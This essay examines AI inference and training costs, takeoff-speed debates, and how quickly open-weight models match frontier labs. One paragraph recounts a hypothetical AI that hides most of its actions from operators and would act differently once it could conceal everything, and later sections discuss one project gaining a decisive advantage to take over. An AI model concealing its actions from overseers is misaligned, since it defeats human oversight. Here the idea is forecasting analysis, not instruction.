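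Emberson and Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates a far steeper decline, with the cost of reaching a given level of performance falling about 13-fold a year since 2023. The estimate uses the cheapest way to reach each level across models, reasoning settings and token budgets. The two results don't contradict each other, because Zhu's per-task data include only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier. A reasonable estimate is therefore that the cost of reaching a given test score fell 5- to 10-fold a year in 2024 and 2025, but it's less clear that prices kept falling at this rate in 2026.

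### Why the price of a token is not the price of a task

A task's cost is the number of tokens it takes multiplied by the price per token. These can move in opposite directions, so token prices alone can be a misleading measure of what a capability costs. Epoch AI reports that in April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million. The number of tokens fell almost ninefold but the cost fell only about threefold, so the price per token must have nearly tripled.

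The term "price per token" also covers several prices. Sellers charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads, and they discount cached input, which is text the model has already processed. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the bill for a coding agent at the list prices of Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model. Output was about 3% of the tokens but at least half of the cost, while cached input was 90% or more of the tokens and roughly a third of the cost. Zhu's index uses a ratio of three input tokens to one output token and ignores caching discounts, so it describes a very different bill.

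At the frontier, developers have increased the amount of inference they use faster than its price has fallen. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the record-setting model on their three tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year, though each test had only five to seven record-setters. As they explain, if inference becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much of it, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. On the science test, scores improved only about half as fast when the researchers held cost constant. Rising spending made much less difference on the maths and software tests.

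### Do expensive abilities stay expensive?

Toby Ord argues that the growing reliance on inference will impose a lasting cost. He thinks reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers to practice problems, helps mainly by teaching the model to make good use of longer reasoning. He compared two charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. Using 100 times as much inference raised the score on a maths test from about 20% to 80%, and he calculated that the same improvement would take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. If he is right, developers will soon find it too expensive to scale up this training and will have to rely on inference. A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over millions of users, but every use of the model incurs a new inference cost.

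METR found that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete has grown exponentially. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord asks whether the costs have also grown exponentially.

In its reply, Epoch AI accepts that new abilities often need a lot of inference at first but disputes that they will keep needing it. Developers train smaller models to match larger ones and find ways to produce each token with less computation. They also teach models to reason more concisely, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. Ord's comparison of agents' costs included only models that were the best available when they came out, so it couldn't show how much the cost of the same ability fell later. Epoch AI gives the example of an AI that can rebuild the web interface of a complex economic model at a cost of $50,000. If costs fell tenfold a year, the same job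 would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

The reply also gives reasons to doubt Ord's figure of 10,000. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axis of its charts, and Ord had to estimate the slopes from a few points. In another study, at much smaller scale, one method of reinforcement learning produced more than twice the improvement of another for the same proportional increase in compute. Better methods could therefore make reinforcement learning yield more improvement for a given proportional increase in compute than it did for o1.

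Epoch AI has some doubts about its own argument. There may be a minimum size below which a model can't work well as a general agent, however good its training. Heavily distilled models also seem more brittle and tend to do better on tests than in other uses, so the price of reaching a given test score may fall faster than the price of useful work.

Rising inference costs don't necessarily mean that AI is becoming less competitive with people. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that these costs rise partly because models now complete larger tasks, which would also cost more to give to a person. Costs hinder automation only if they rise relative to human wages. In another post, Redwood Research estimates that the best models complete tasks at the limit of their ability for about 3% of the human cost, and that this share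 hasn't risen as models have improved. The limit here is the length of task a model completes half the time, so users would also have to pay to check the work and redo the failures.

The Redwood estimate makes it less likely that the first human-level software will cost more than the people it could replace, but doesn't rule it out, since o3-preview cost at least five times as much as a person on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The length of any delay before the software matched the human price would depend heavily on which price trend continues. A system that started at 100 times the human price would match it in two years if costs fell tenfold a year, in just under three if they fell fivefold a year, and in nine if they fell 40% a year, which is Zhu's rate for tokens.

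These calculations assume that sellers pass on their savings, which they may not do during a shortage of computing power. Epoch AI expects such a shortage to raise the price of frontier models and push everyday users towards smaller ones, though it also expects those smaller models to match today's frontier quickly.

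## What does it cost to move the frontier, and does it move in jumps?

The cost of beating the best model has kept rising, even though existing models become cheaper to match every year. Epoch AI estimates that developers of frontier language models have increased their training compute about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of fourfold to sixfold. Its *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, gives the same rate. Epoch AI also found growth of about fourfold a year among notable models between 2010 and 2022. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, roughly 130 times the estimate for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp.

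A frontier this expensive could slow when developers run short of money or chips. It could also jump if somebody suddenly spent far more than anyone had before, or found a method everyone else had missed.

### What the bill includes

Figures for training compute usually cover only the final run, which produces the released model. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that only about $500 million of this went to final runs for released models such as GPT-4.5. The other 90% paid for experiments, synthetic training data, basic research and "derisking" runs, which are trials that prepare for a final run. These figures are rough because they combine press reports of OpenAI's expenses with estimates of what each model cost to train.

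Experiments are expensive because developers have to test an idea at several model sizes. One that saves compute in a small model may do nothing for a large one. Epoch AI gives this as a reason most of the compute at AI companies goes to experiments. Developers also pay to test the ideas that fail.

A rival who learns which ideas worked can skip many of these tests. If it could skip all of them, it would need only a tenth of OpenAI's research compute, a saving equal to a year of progress if costs fall tenfold a year. The real saving is smaller, because some of OpenAI's experiments were for later models and the rival would need to run some of its own. Still, the earlier estimate counted only the final run, so it understates the cost of going first.

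A better model doesn't always need a larger final training run. OpenAI had previously used about 100 times as much training compute for each whole-number version of GPT as for the one before, but GPT-5 took less than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI. By Ho and colleagues' measure, GPT-5 was still about a year of frontier progress ahead. The fivefold trend is therefore a poor guide to any single release. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to the trend, though perhaps not for long.

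Part of the growth in training compute came from running the same chips for longer. Epoch AI finds that training runs have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It argues that a run of more than about nine months isn't worthwhile, because chips and methods improve in the meantime and a developer who started later could overtake the first. At that rate, frontier developers would reach the nine-month limit around 2027. If they did nothing to compensate, growth in training compute would then slow from fivefold a year to about 3.6-fold.

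### How long spending can keep growing

OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its total compute grew faster, about fourfold a year according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), because newer chips do more computation per watt. By the end of 2025 it had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, an Nvidia chip used as a common unit of compute. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing that year and, according to Epoch AI, has committed to about $50 billion in 2026.

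Even so, OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the AI compute operating worldwide at the end of 2025. Together, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier teams at Google and Meta probably used less than half. Much of the rest runs other companies' models or the systems that choose what people see on social media. The leaders can therefore grow faster than the chip industry for a few years by taking a larger share. Epoch AI illustrates the limit with two companies that together hold 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world total triples. They would hold about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five.

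From then on, the leaders' compute could grow only about as fast as everyone's. Spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. For the leaders' compute to keep growing fourfold a year, that spending would have to more than double annually, even as chips improve. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically. Otherwise the frontier would slow but not stop, because even a flat budget buys new chips each year.

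Time is a constraint too. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of how long a developer has to wait for more compute at different levels of investment.

| Compute investment | What the developer needs | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rented chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Its own chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | A new data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
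| $30 billion | A major upgrade to a chip factory | About 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in investment adds roughly a year of delay. Investors who don't know whether a thousandfold increase would pay off will probably fund it in stages and check the results of each stage before funding the next, so the delays add up. At a growth rate of 2.2-fold a year, OpenAI would reach a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030. With the delays, Epoch AI expects this around 2035.

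The five-year delay is very uncertain. Elsewhere in the same essay, Epoch AI estimates eight months for each tenfold increase and considers four months plausible. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years is typical. OpenAI's spending hasn't slowed yet, since its 2026 budget is about triple the previous year's. Some of that money may be going to higher prices caused by scarcity, though, as the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026.

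By the earlier arithmetic, the frontier would rise about a third more slowly if the leader's budget stopped growing. Efficiency gains would probably slow too, because researchers would have less compute for experiments.

### Would a slightly worse system come first?

None of these trends rules out a sudden leap by one developer. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, have long disagreed about whether to expect one. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued for gradual progress. He reasoned that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one, which will already transform the world.

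He also argues from investors' incentives. If investors would pay some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, it would have been worth spending half as much six months earlier on an AI that could only transform it, because the earlier investors would have made enormous profits in those six months. If many companies are looking for such opportunities, one of them should already have taken this one.

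Part of Christiano's case is that if general intelligence is as useful as people think, designers will accept a slow or expensive system to get it sooner. The first general AI should therefore arrive early, be weak or costly, and improve from there. OpenAI's o3-preview followed this pattern on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. If human-level software arrives in the same way, the trailing edge will determine much of what happens next.

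Christiano and Yudkowsky debated this in an online chat in September 2021, and MIRI (2021) published the transcript that November. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Christiano suggested measuring AI progress by how fast the compute needed for a given task falls. Yudkowsky answered that this would be cool to measure but not obviously relevant to anything important. He cares about when a system first crosses certain thresholds, and he learns little about that from a drop in the compute needed for abilities below them.

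Yudkowsky accepts that a slightly worse AI will exist but denies that it must be nearly as powerful. A system with 95% of the necessary parts may have far less than 95% of the ability. He points out that nobody ran a cryptocurrency with a tenth of Bitcoin's transactions a year before Bitcoin. His clearest example of a threshold is a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times the size of the last and grows if it is 1.001 times. He thinks self-improving AI could have a similar threshold.

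A threshold can also come from the AI's situation. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators. It has good reason to do nothing suspicious, because they would catch it. A slightly better AI that can hide everything has no such reason, so a small improvement in concealment may change its behaviour completely.

Yudkowsky's main evidence for jumps is the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Their brains are similar in most respects, yet humans build nuclear plants and chimpanzees build nothing even a tenth as impressive. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting for technology. A trait that isn't under selection can change abruptly when something else changes, whereas AI developers work directly on making their systems useful and will pick up partial improvements as they go. Yudkowsky answers that it doesn't matter what evolution was selecting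 for. A modest change to a brain produced a very broad set of abilities, so designs with this property exist, and AI researchers might come across one.

The human case shows that a leap is possible, but not how likely one is. Christiano's reply works only if useful systems exist partway along the route to general intelligence. Yudkowsky thinks evolution's route had none, though he allowed that training on huge datasets might lead AI along a different one. He noted that by 2021 GPT-3 already had a shallow kind of generality unlike any animal's.

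The disagreement over AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, is closer to one that evidence could settle. Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo as a break in the trend. Christiano replied that individual programmers or small groups had written most Go programs before a large company put a whole team on the problem. He guessed that a plot of playing strength against research spending would have shown nothing strange, although he admitted that he didn't know the history in detail. He expects companies to have invested trillions of dollars in AI by the time it is close to transforming the world, so no newcomer could get ahead simply by being the first to spend serious money.

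Yudkowsky wasn't persuaded, because particular ideas can be neglected even when total investment is large. Companies were spending billions on better software when DeepMind built AlphaGo, but no other well-funded team was trying to build a system like it. The Wright brothers' budget was a tiny part of what the world spent on transport. A dangerous AI could likewise come from an odd prototype on the fringe of a well-funded field. The cost of failed experiments gives this some support. As Epoch AI observes, a failed gamble costs more when the training run is larger, so the richest companies have a reason to stick to methods they know, while poorer ones have more reason to try something radical.

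Christiano said he would move closer to Yudkowsky's view if the world had spent $100 billion on AI research in all of history and then spent $1 trillion in a single year. Actual spending has grown fast, but much more steadily. The largest cloud companies have been increasing their capital spending by about 70% a year, and even OpenAI plans only a threefold increase for 2026. These figures cover chips and buildings more than research, but they aren't evidence that anyone is about to outspend the whole field tenfold.

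The two men's positions are less absolute than the debate suggests. Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Continuous progress can also be very quick, as *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* points out, so it might give people little more time to react than a jump would.

### What each view predicts about revenue

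Christiano expects AI companies to earn enormous sums before takeoff. In the 2021 exchange, he suggested that by the time hundreds of billions of dollars were going into automating AI research at a company like Google, AI revenues would probably be in the trillions. Google and its peers might then make up 10% to 20% of the American economy. He also expects individual products to grow in stages. He guessed that revenue from Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, would quickly reach something less than $10 million a year and then double annually.

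Yudkowsky's view is compatible with almost any amount of AI revenue before takeoff. He thought AI might produce a hundred-billion-dollar industry or stagnate for years. He also expected regulation to keep AI out of housing, medicine and much else, so that even a very capable system might earn little. He held most firmly that the AI that ends the world need not have an earlier version that earned a trillion dollars. Christiano complained that such a view could fit any result until the very end, and the two never agreed on a bet about AI revenue.

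Revenue since then modestly supports Christiano's view. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and reportedly approached $45 billion by May. Christiano's view requires large revenues before takeoff, while Yudkowsky's only allows them, but these sums are still far short of trillions. The growth has also been much faster than the yearly doubling Christiano guessed for Codex, with Anthropic's revenue growing about tenfold in 2025 and then more than tripling in three months.

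### Jumps in past technologies

Christiano's argument assumes that sudden leaps are rare in technology generally. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last revised in 2020) examined that assumption. The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, if a record had been rising by 2 units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, which counts as a jump of 95 years. They called a jump large if it was worth at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new record to stand well outside it.

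The researchers examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. Twelve of the trends, or 32%, had at least one large and robust jump, and ten events caused all of these jumps. Because the researchers chose areas where they expected to find jumps, 32% is roughly an upper limit for technologies of this kind. Such jumps are uncommon, but not rare enough for a forecaster to rule one out in AI.

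Two of the case studies were about AI. The rating of the best chess program never jumped by as much as ten years' worth of progress between 1984 and 2018. Neither did accuracy in image recognition when AlexNet appeared in 2012, although many people remember AlexNet as a breakthrough. This is weaker evidence for smooth progress than it seems, because a year of progress in a fast-moving field is already a lot. A sudden gain worth two years of recent AI progress could matter greatly for takeoff, but the study would not have counted it as even a moderate jump.

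Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains how the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic produced a jump in crossing speed, at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but those gains couldn't affect the Atlantic record until 1919, when aeroplanes could fly the roughly 1,600 miles required. The record then reflected many years of gains in a single step. Such jumps are sometimes predictable. Grace thinks an observer in the 1950s could have forecast one in the speed of long-range weapons, because a ballistic missile must travel extremely fast to cross an ocean.

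AI could produce the same effect. Suppose a job has 50 steps and any mistake ruins it. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time would finish about one job in 200. At 99%, it would finish about three in five. Reliability on single steps could improve gradually for years while the number of finished jobs stayed near zero and then rose steeply.

Nuclear weapons are the example closest to Yudkowsky's argument. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half the power of TNT per unit of weight to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times the power of TNT. Grace points to a newly discovered source of energy, the critical mass threshold, and a project that cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. Also, by the time scientists understood that such weapons were possible, they were already worth a huge effort. AI today meets some of these conditions,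 but developers have invested heavily in it for years, so they are less likely to have missed an opportunity that large.

Nuclear weapons also show how the two edges can differ, since the best performance jumped by thousands of years' worth of progress while the cost of destruction may have stayed on trend. AI Impacts found no clear sign that the first nuclear weapons delivered more explosive power per dollar than ordinary bombs, though the evidence was weak. They still changed the world, because a single bomb could do what had previously taken a fleet of aircraft. If one very capable AI could do something decisive alone, its price would matter just as little.

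In other cases, a record had little effect because it cost too much. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It lost money for years, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for four decades. A developer willing to spend heavily can push the frontier far ahead of the trend, but others may have no reason to follow until the cost falls.

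### What recent measurements show

The Epoch Capabilities Index, the broadest measure of the AI frontier, has been rising steadily. It uses the method of Ho and colleagues. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in late 2024. An earlier Epoch AI analysis put the rate at about 15 points a year and found that progress had nearly doubled in speed around April 2024. This was a faster rate of progress rather than a jump, but it would bring every later level of ability sooner.

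Scores on some individual tests have risen much more abruptly. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, puts the player in simple games without explaining the rules. People can solve all of them. The best AI score at launch was about 0.5%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in early September.

Much of this apparent leap comes from the way tests work. A score stays near zero while almost every problem is too hard, rises quickly once many problems come within reach, and flattens out near 100%. Converting the scores to log-odds corrects for this. In percentage points, the ARC-AGI-3 record rose by 30 in about four months and then by another 33 in six weeks, which looks like a sharp acceleration. In log-odds, it rose from −5.3 to −0.8 and then to 0.5, or roughly one unit a month in both periods. These scores are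 consistent with steady improvement, but three are too few to establish a trend, and the first is so close to zero that a tiny error would change its log-odds noticeably.

The improvement was unusually fast even on this scale. The total gain was 5.8 in six months, while in Mertens and colleagues' data the best MMLU-Pro score rose by 2.5 between two models released about a year and a half apart. Either the skills that ARC-AGI-3 tests improved faster than most, or developers targeted them. Such a gain barely changes the capabilities index, which averages over many tests. The index is therefore a good guide to general progress but a poor one to any single ability, including the ability to do AI research.

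The 62.7% score also depends on the harness, the software that presents the game to the model, carries out its moves and manages its memory. ARC Prize obtained that score with its Standard harness, which it uses to compare models from different companies. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed for long sessions. The model was the same in both cases, so the difference shows that improving the software around a model can raise its usable ability a long way without another training run.

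Spending more on inference can also raise a model's score. The cost of running the record-setting model has risen several-fold a year on some tests, so a smooth trend in record scores partly reflects growing budgets. This fits Christiano's expectation that new abilities first appear at a high price. If spending stalled, the measured frontier could therefore advance more slowly even if researchers kept finding better methods at the same rate.

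METR uses another scale, the time a skilled person would need for a task that an AI completes half the time. This "time horizon" was about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview about a year later. Although the increase is large in hours, it amounts to at least four doublings, in line with METR's finding that the horizon has recently doubled about every three months. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long, so the measure can't reliably show a sudden jump beyond that level.

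More recent estimates suggest that progress may have sped up again. According to Globaia's summary of METR's work, METR guesses that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and it ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 times. METR thinks 1.4 is closer to the truth if Anthropic was behind the frontier in 2025 and has since been catching up. That figure would be too low if other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to the tests.

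## How soon do others match the leader?

In 2026, the best open-weight models were three to ten months behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. The figure depends on the test and on release dates, which don't show how long a leader has had a capability before selling it.

### How a capability spreads

A follower can get a capability that the leader already has in several ways, and they avoid different parts of the cost.

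| Route | Cost it avoids | Can it put a follower ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent rediscovery | None, except the risk that the goal is impossible | Yes, if the follower finds something better |
| Published methods | Some experiments | Only if the follower adds ideas or compute |
| Hiring the leader's staff | Many experiments, including failed ones | Only if the follower adds ideas or compute |
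| Distillation | Part of the training | Not by itself |
| Released weights | All the training | Only if the follower trains the model further |
| Stolen weights | All the training | Only if the thief trains the model further |
| Paid access | Training and hardware | No |

In an essay on companies with about a tenth of the leaders' compute, Epoch AI distinguishes overtaking from catching up. Such a company can pass the leaders only with better methods or data of its own. Copying the leaders helps indirectly, because a follower that has caught up needs a smaller breakthrough to get ahead. But a technique narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader.

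Epoch AI doubts that the smaller companies innovate faster, even if they take more risks, because the leaders can run more experiments and pay more for talent. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for purchasing power.

Followers can rediscover a method quickly once they know it works. An academic team had only a rough description of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. Within seven months the team had built a system that scored about 80% on a standard accuracy measure, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90%. Several companies produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, and Epoch AI repeats a rumour that Anthropic did so in about two weeks.

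Researchers who change jobs carry ideas from leaders to followers and back, and leaders also read what followers publish. Even a follower that learned all of a leader's secrets on release day would need perhaps three months for a training run. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), still use much more compute for experiments than for final runs, so imitation hasn't eliminated their need to experiment.

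Distillation favours followers more clearly, because the leader has already paid for the model that generates the training data. DeepSeek's R1 scored 97% on a maths test and 72% on GPQA Diamond, a science test. A model with 32 billion parameters distilled from R1 scored 94% and 62%. One with 1.5 billion still scored 84% in maths, but its 34% in science was not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

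A follower needs little data to distill a leader's model. About 4 billion tokens were enough for the R1 models, and MiniMax, which Anthropic has accused of distillation, may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation lets a follower match a broad set of abilities with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. A leader can make distillation harder by limiting its best model to selected customers.

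Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, a newsletter article about the model Z.ai announced in August 2026, plays down the role of distillation, or training on another model's answers. Z.ai attributes the improvement over GLM-5.2 entirely to more post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. The company used more compute and more varied practice tasks for reinforcement learning. A developer can't extract the environments for those tasks, or the systems that run them, from another model's answers. It may be able to buy them, since American data companies reportedly sell to Chinese developers, though the size of that trade isn't publicly known.

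Released weights save a follower the whole cost of training, and the developer can't take them back. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. A thief who stole a leader's weights would also avoid the cost of training, and one with more hardware than the leader could run more copies of the model, or train it further and overtake the leader.

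Paid access has the shortest delay, since customers get the capability on release day. However, the seller can monitor them, raise the price or withdraw the model.

### The measured lags

Open-weight models are the easiest followers to study because anyone can test them. They once lagged much further behind the leading models than they do now. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an open model took more than a year to match GPT-4.

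In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag on its Capabilities Index at three months, or about 7 points. For the period since January 2026, it found an average lag of four months and 8 points. But the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points represents nearly seven months of progress, not four.

*How far behind are open models?*, a forum analysis of 17 tests, measures how long open models take to reach a score after a closed model first reaches it, using scores five percentage points apart on most tests. Open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions but eight to ten months behind on tests with private questions, likely because developers tune their models to public tests or fail to remove all the questions from their training data. The lag was shortest in January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 matched some of o1-preview's scores after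 4.3 months, and has grown since.

Private tests can also make open models look further behind than they are. Testers often use outside companies to host these models, and faulty hosting can lower their scores. OpenAI also has access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, which counts as a private test, so its models' scores there may be inflated.

The dates also measure only past lags. If an open model matches a closed one from eight months ago, followers may still take more or less than eight months to match today's leader.

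Three groups measured how far GLM-5.2 was behind the leader when Z.ai released it in June 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the Artificial Analysis index. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), combined tests of software engineering, science, mathematics and hacking.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. It also had models attack simulated networks without human help. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours.

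| What the test measures | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Overall capability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Attacks on simulated networks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The lag was longest on the long attacks, which are closest to real work. AISI treats that result as weaker evidence because it has few simulated networks and can't tell whether models get stuck because they lack hacking skill or because they lose track of a long task. The networks also have no active defenders.

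AISI's estimate of the lag, four to seven months, is shorter than the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025, but the lag may not keep shrinking. *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's running list of findings, estimated in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 lagged by six to seven months on a hacking index. Epoch AI also says that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on that index. AISI says its results don't predict how soon open models will match a jump like that.

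### What equal scores leave out

Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability. CAISI's results on PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, don't support that. GLM-5.2 scored 42%, Opus 4.8 61% and Mythos Preview 80%. On a public set of maths problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98% and Mythos Preview 95%, but scores that close to 100% can't show much difference between models.

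Followers may also have a narrower range of abilities than the leaders. Interconnects notes that Z.ai's main models handle only text and can concentrate on the most valuable uses, while OpenAI and Anthropic have to serve far more kinds of customers. The forum analysis speculates that the lag is even longer on real work than on private tests, because the leaders have more varied data and more feedback from businesses.

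Still, an older capability can be enough for a particular job, and followers often sell it for less. A long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, which got about as far. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six releases of Firefox for roughly $1,000 each. The model worked from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users.

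Capable models take longer to become available for home use than to become available at all. In August 2025, Epoch AI compared frontier models with models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card, using four popular measures of performance. The small models lagged by 6 to 12 months on a card costing under $2,500, according to a copy of the study on Longterm Wiki. Epoch AI warns that the lag in real use may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests.

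### Can falling costs explain the lags?

By the earlier delay formula, a follower that trains its own model on a constant budget one-hundredth of the leader's could catch up in four months only if training costs fell a millionfold a year. With one-tenth of the leader's budget, it would need a thousandfold annual fall. Epoch AI estimates that costs fall sixfold a year, and the highest estimate, MIRI's, is 60-fold. Over four months, a sixfold annual fall makes up for a budget difference of only about 1.8-fold, and a 60-fold fall makes up for about 3.9-fold.

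The known differences in budget are much larger. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI. CAISI reports that Zhipu's revenue that year was $105 million. Its market value has since reached about $65 billion, though, which should help it raise more money.

Training runs differ by a similar factor. Epoch AI estimates 4.4 × 10^24 operations for Z.ai's GLM-4.7 and 5.8 × 10^24 for Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Its speculative figure for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10^25, or 11 to 15 times as much. DeepSeek-R1 took about a tenth of the compute that Epoch AI guesses for o1, and came out about four months after o1-preview. To explain this on its own, the compute needed for a given capability would have to have been falling about 600-fold a year. But reasoning was an unusually large efficiency improvement, and followers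 could copy the idea.

The mismatch is smaller if the real lag is longer. If a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget takes nine months to match the leader, as on the private tests, costs would have to fall about 22-fold a year. That rate is within the range of published estimates, although the highest estimates include distilled models and so already count some copying.

The measured lag also depends on how long labs hold models before releasing them. According to Interconnects, Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic tend to take months and very likely have far better models internally. Suppose a leader finishes a model three months before release, and a follower releases an equal one four months after that release. The measured lag is four months, but the follower was seven months behind. If the follower had a tenth of the leader's budget,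 costs would need to fall about 52-fold a year for it to match the model in seven months, compared with a thousandfold a year to match it in four.

At the sixfold annual fall that Epoch AI estimates, however, even nine months makes up for only a 3.8-fold difference in budgets. Copying must therefore explain much of how followers catch up, unless budgets are closer than they appear. This makes the trailing edge partly dependent on the leading edge. Followers that rely on the leader's models and ideas would catch up more slowly if the leader kept those secret, and would have less to copy if the frontier stalled.

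### Can a short lead become decisive?

A lead of a few months means a larger capability gap when the frontier moves faster. The frontier sped up in 2024 from about 8 index points a year to about 15, by Epoch AI's count, so a four-month lead grew from under 3 points to 5. If progress sped up another tenfold and the lead stayed at four months, the gap would be 50 points, more than the 33 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5.5 Pro, which were released three years apart.

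Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one project's lead over its rivals could let it take over the world even if takeoff is gradual. A "decisive strategic advantage" is a technological or other lead large enough to take over the world, whether or not anyone uses it. A "soft takeoff" is roughly like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Many people thought a soft takeoff would prevent such an advantage, because trade and theft would keep rivals close behind and coalitions would form against any leader.

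Kokotajlo argues that for much of history, a 30-year lead in technology probably wasn't enough to defeat everyone else, but during and after the Industrial Revolution it probably was. He reasons that if the lead needed shrinks in proportion as progress accelerates, 0.3 to 3 years would be enough in a soft takeoff. He thinks leads that long are fairly common in technology, and that one project might keep its lead for the few years that matter.

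One objection to the idea that an AI leader could take over the world is that no country did so during the Industrial Revolution. Kokotajlo answered that the leading country's rivals had decades to copy from a whole economy. He argued that an AI company could keep its ideas to itself, and that spies would have only months or a few years to get them.

Kokotajlo later wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that in this argument he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If two identical cars accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public discoveries, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars. The distance grows slightly, but the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically. If everyone innovates ten times as fast, keeping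 a three-year lead takes ten times as many secret ideas.

As in the delay formula, faster shared progress shortens a follower's delay without narrowing the capability gap. For the lead to stay at four months while the frontier accelerates, much of the acceleration must come from something the leader doesn't share. Epoch AI suggests one candidate, that frontier companies can run more of the best AIs on their own research. Interconnects suggests an opposite effect, that companies that release early could benefit more if improving a model depends on user data.

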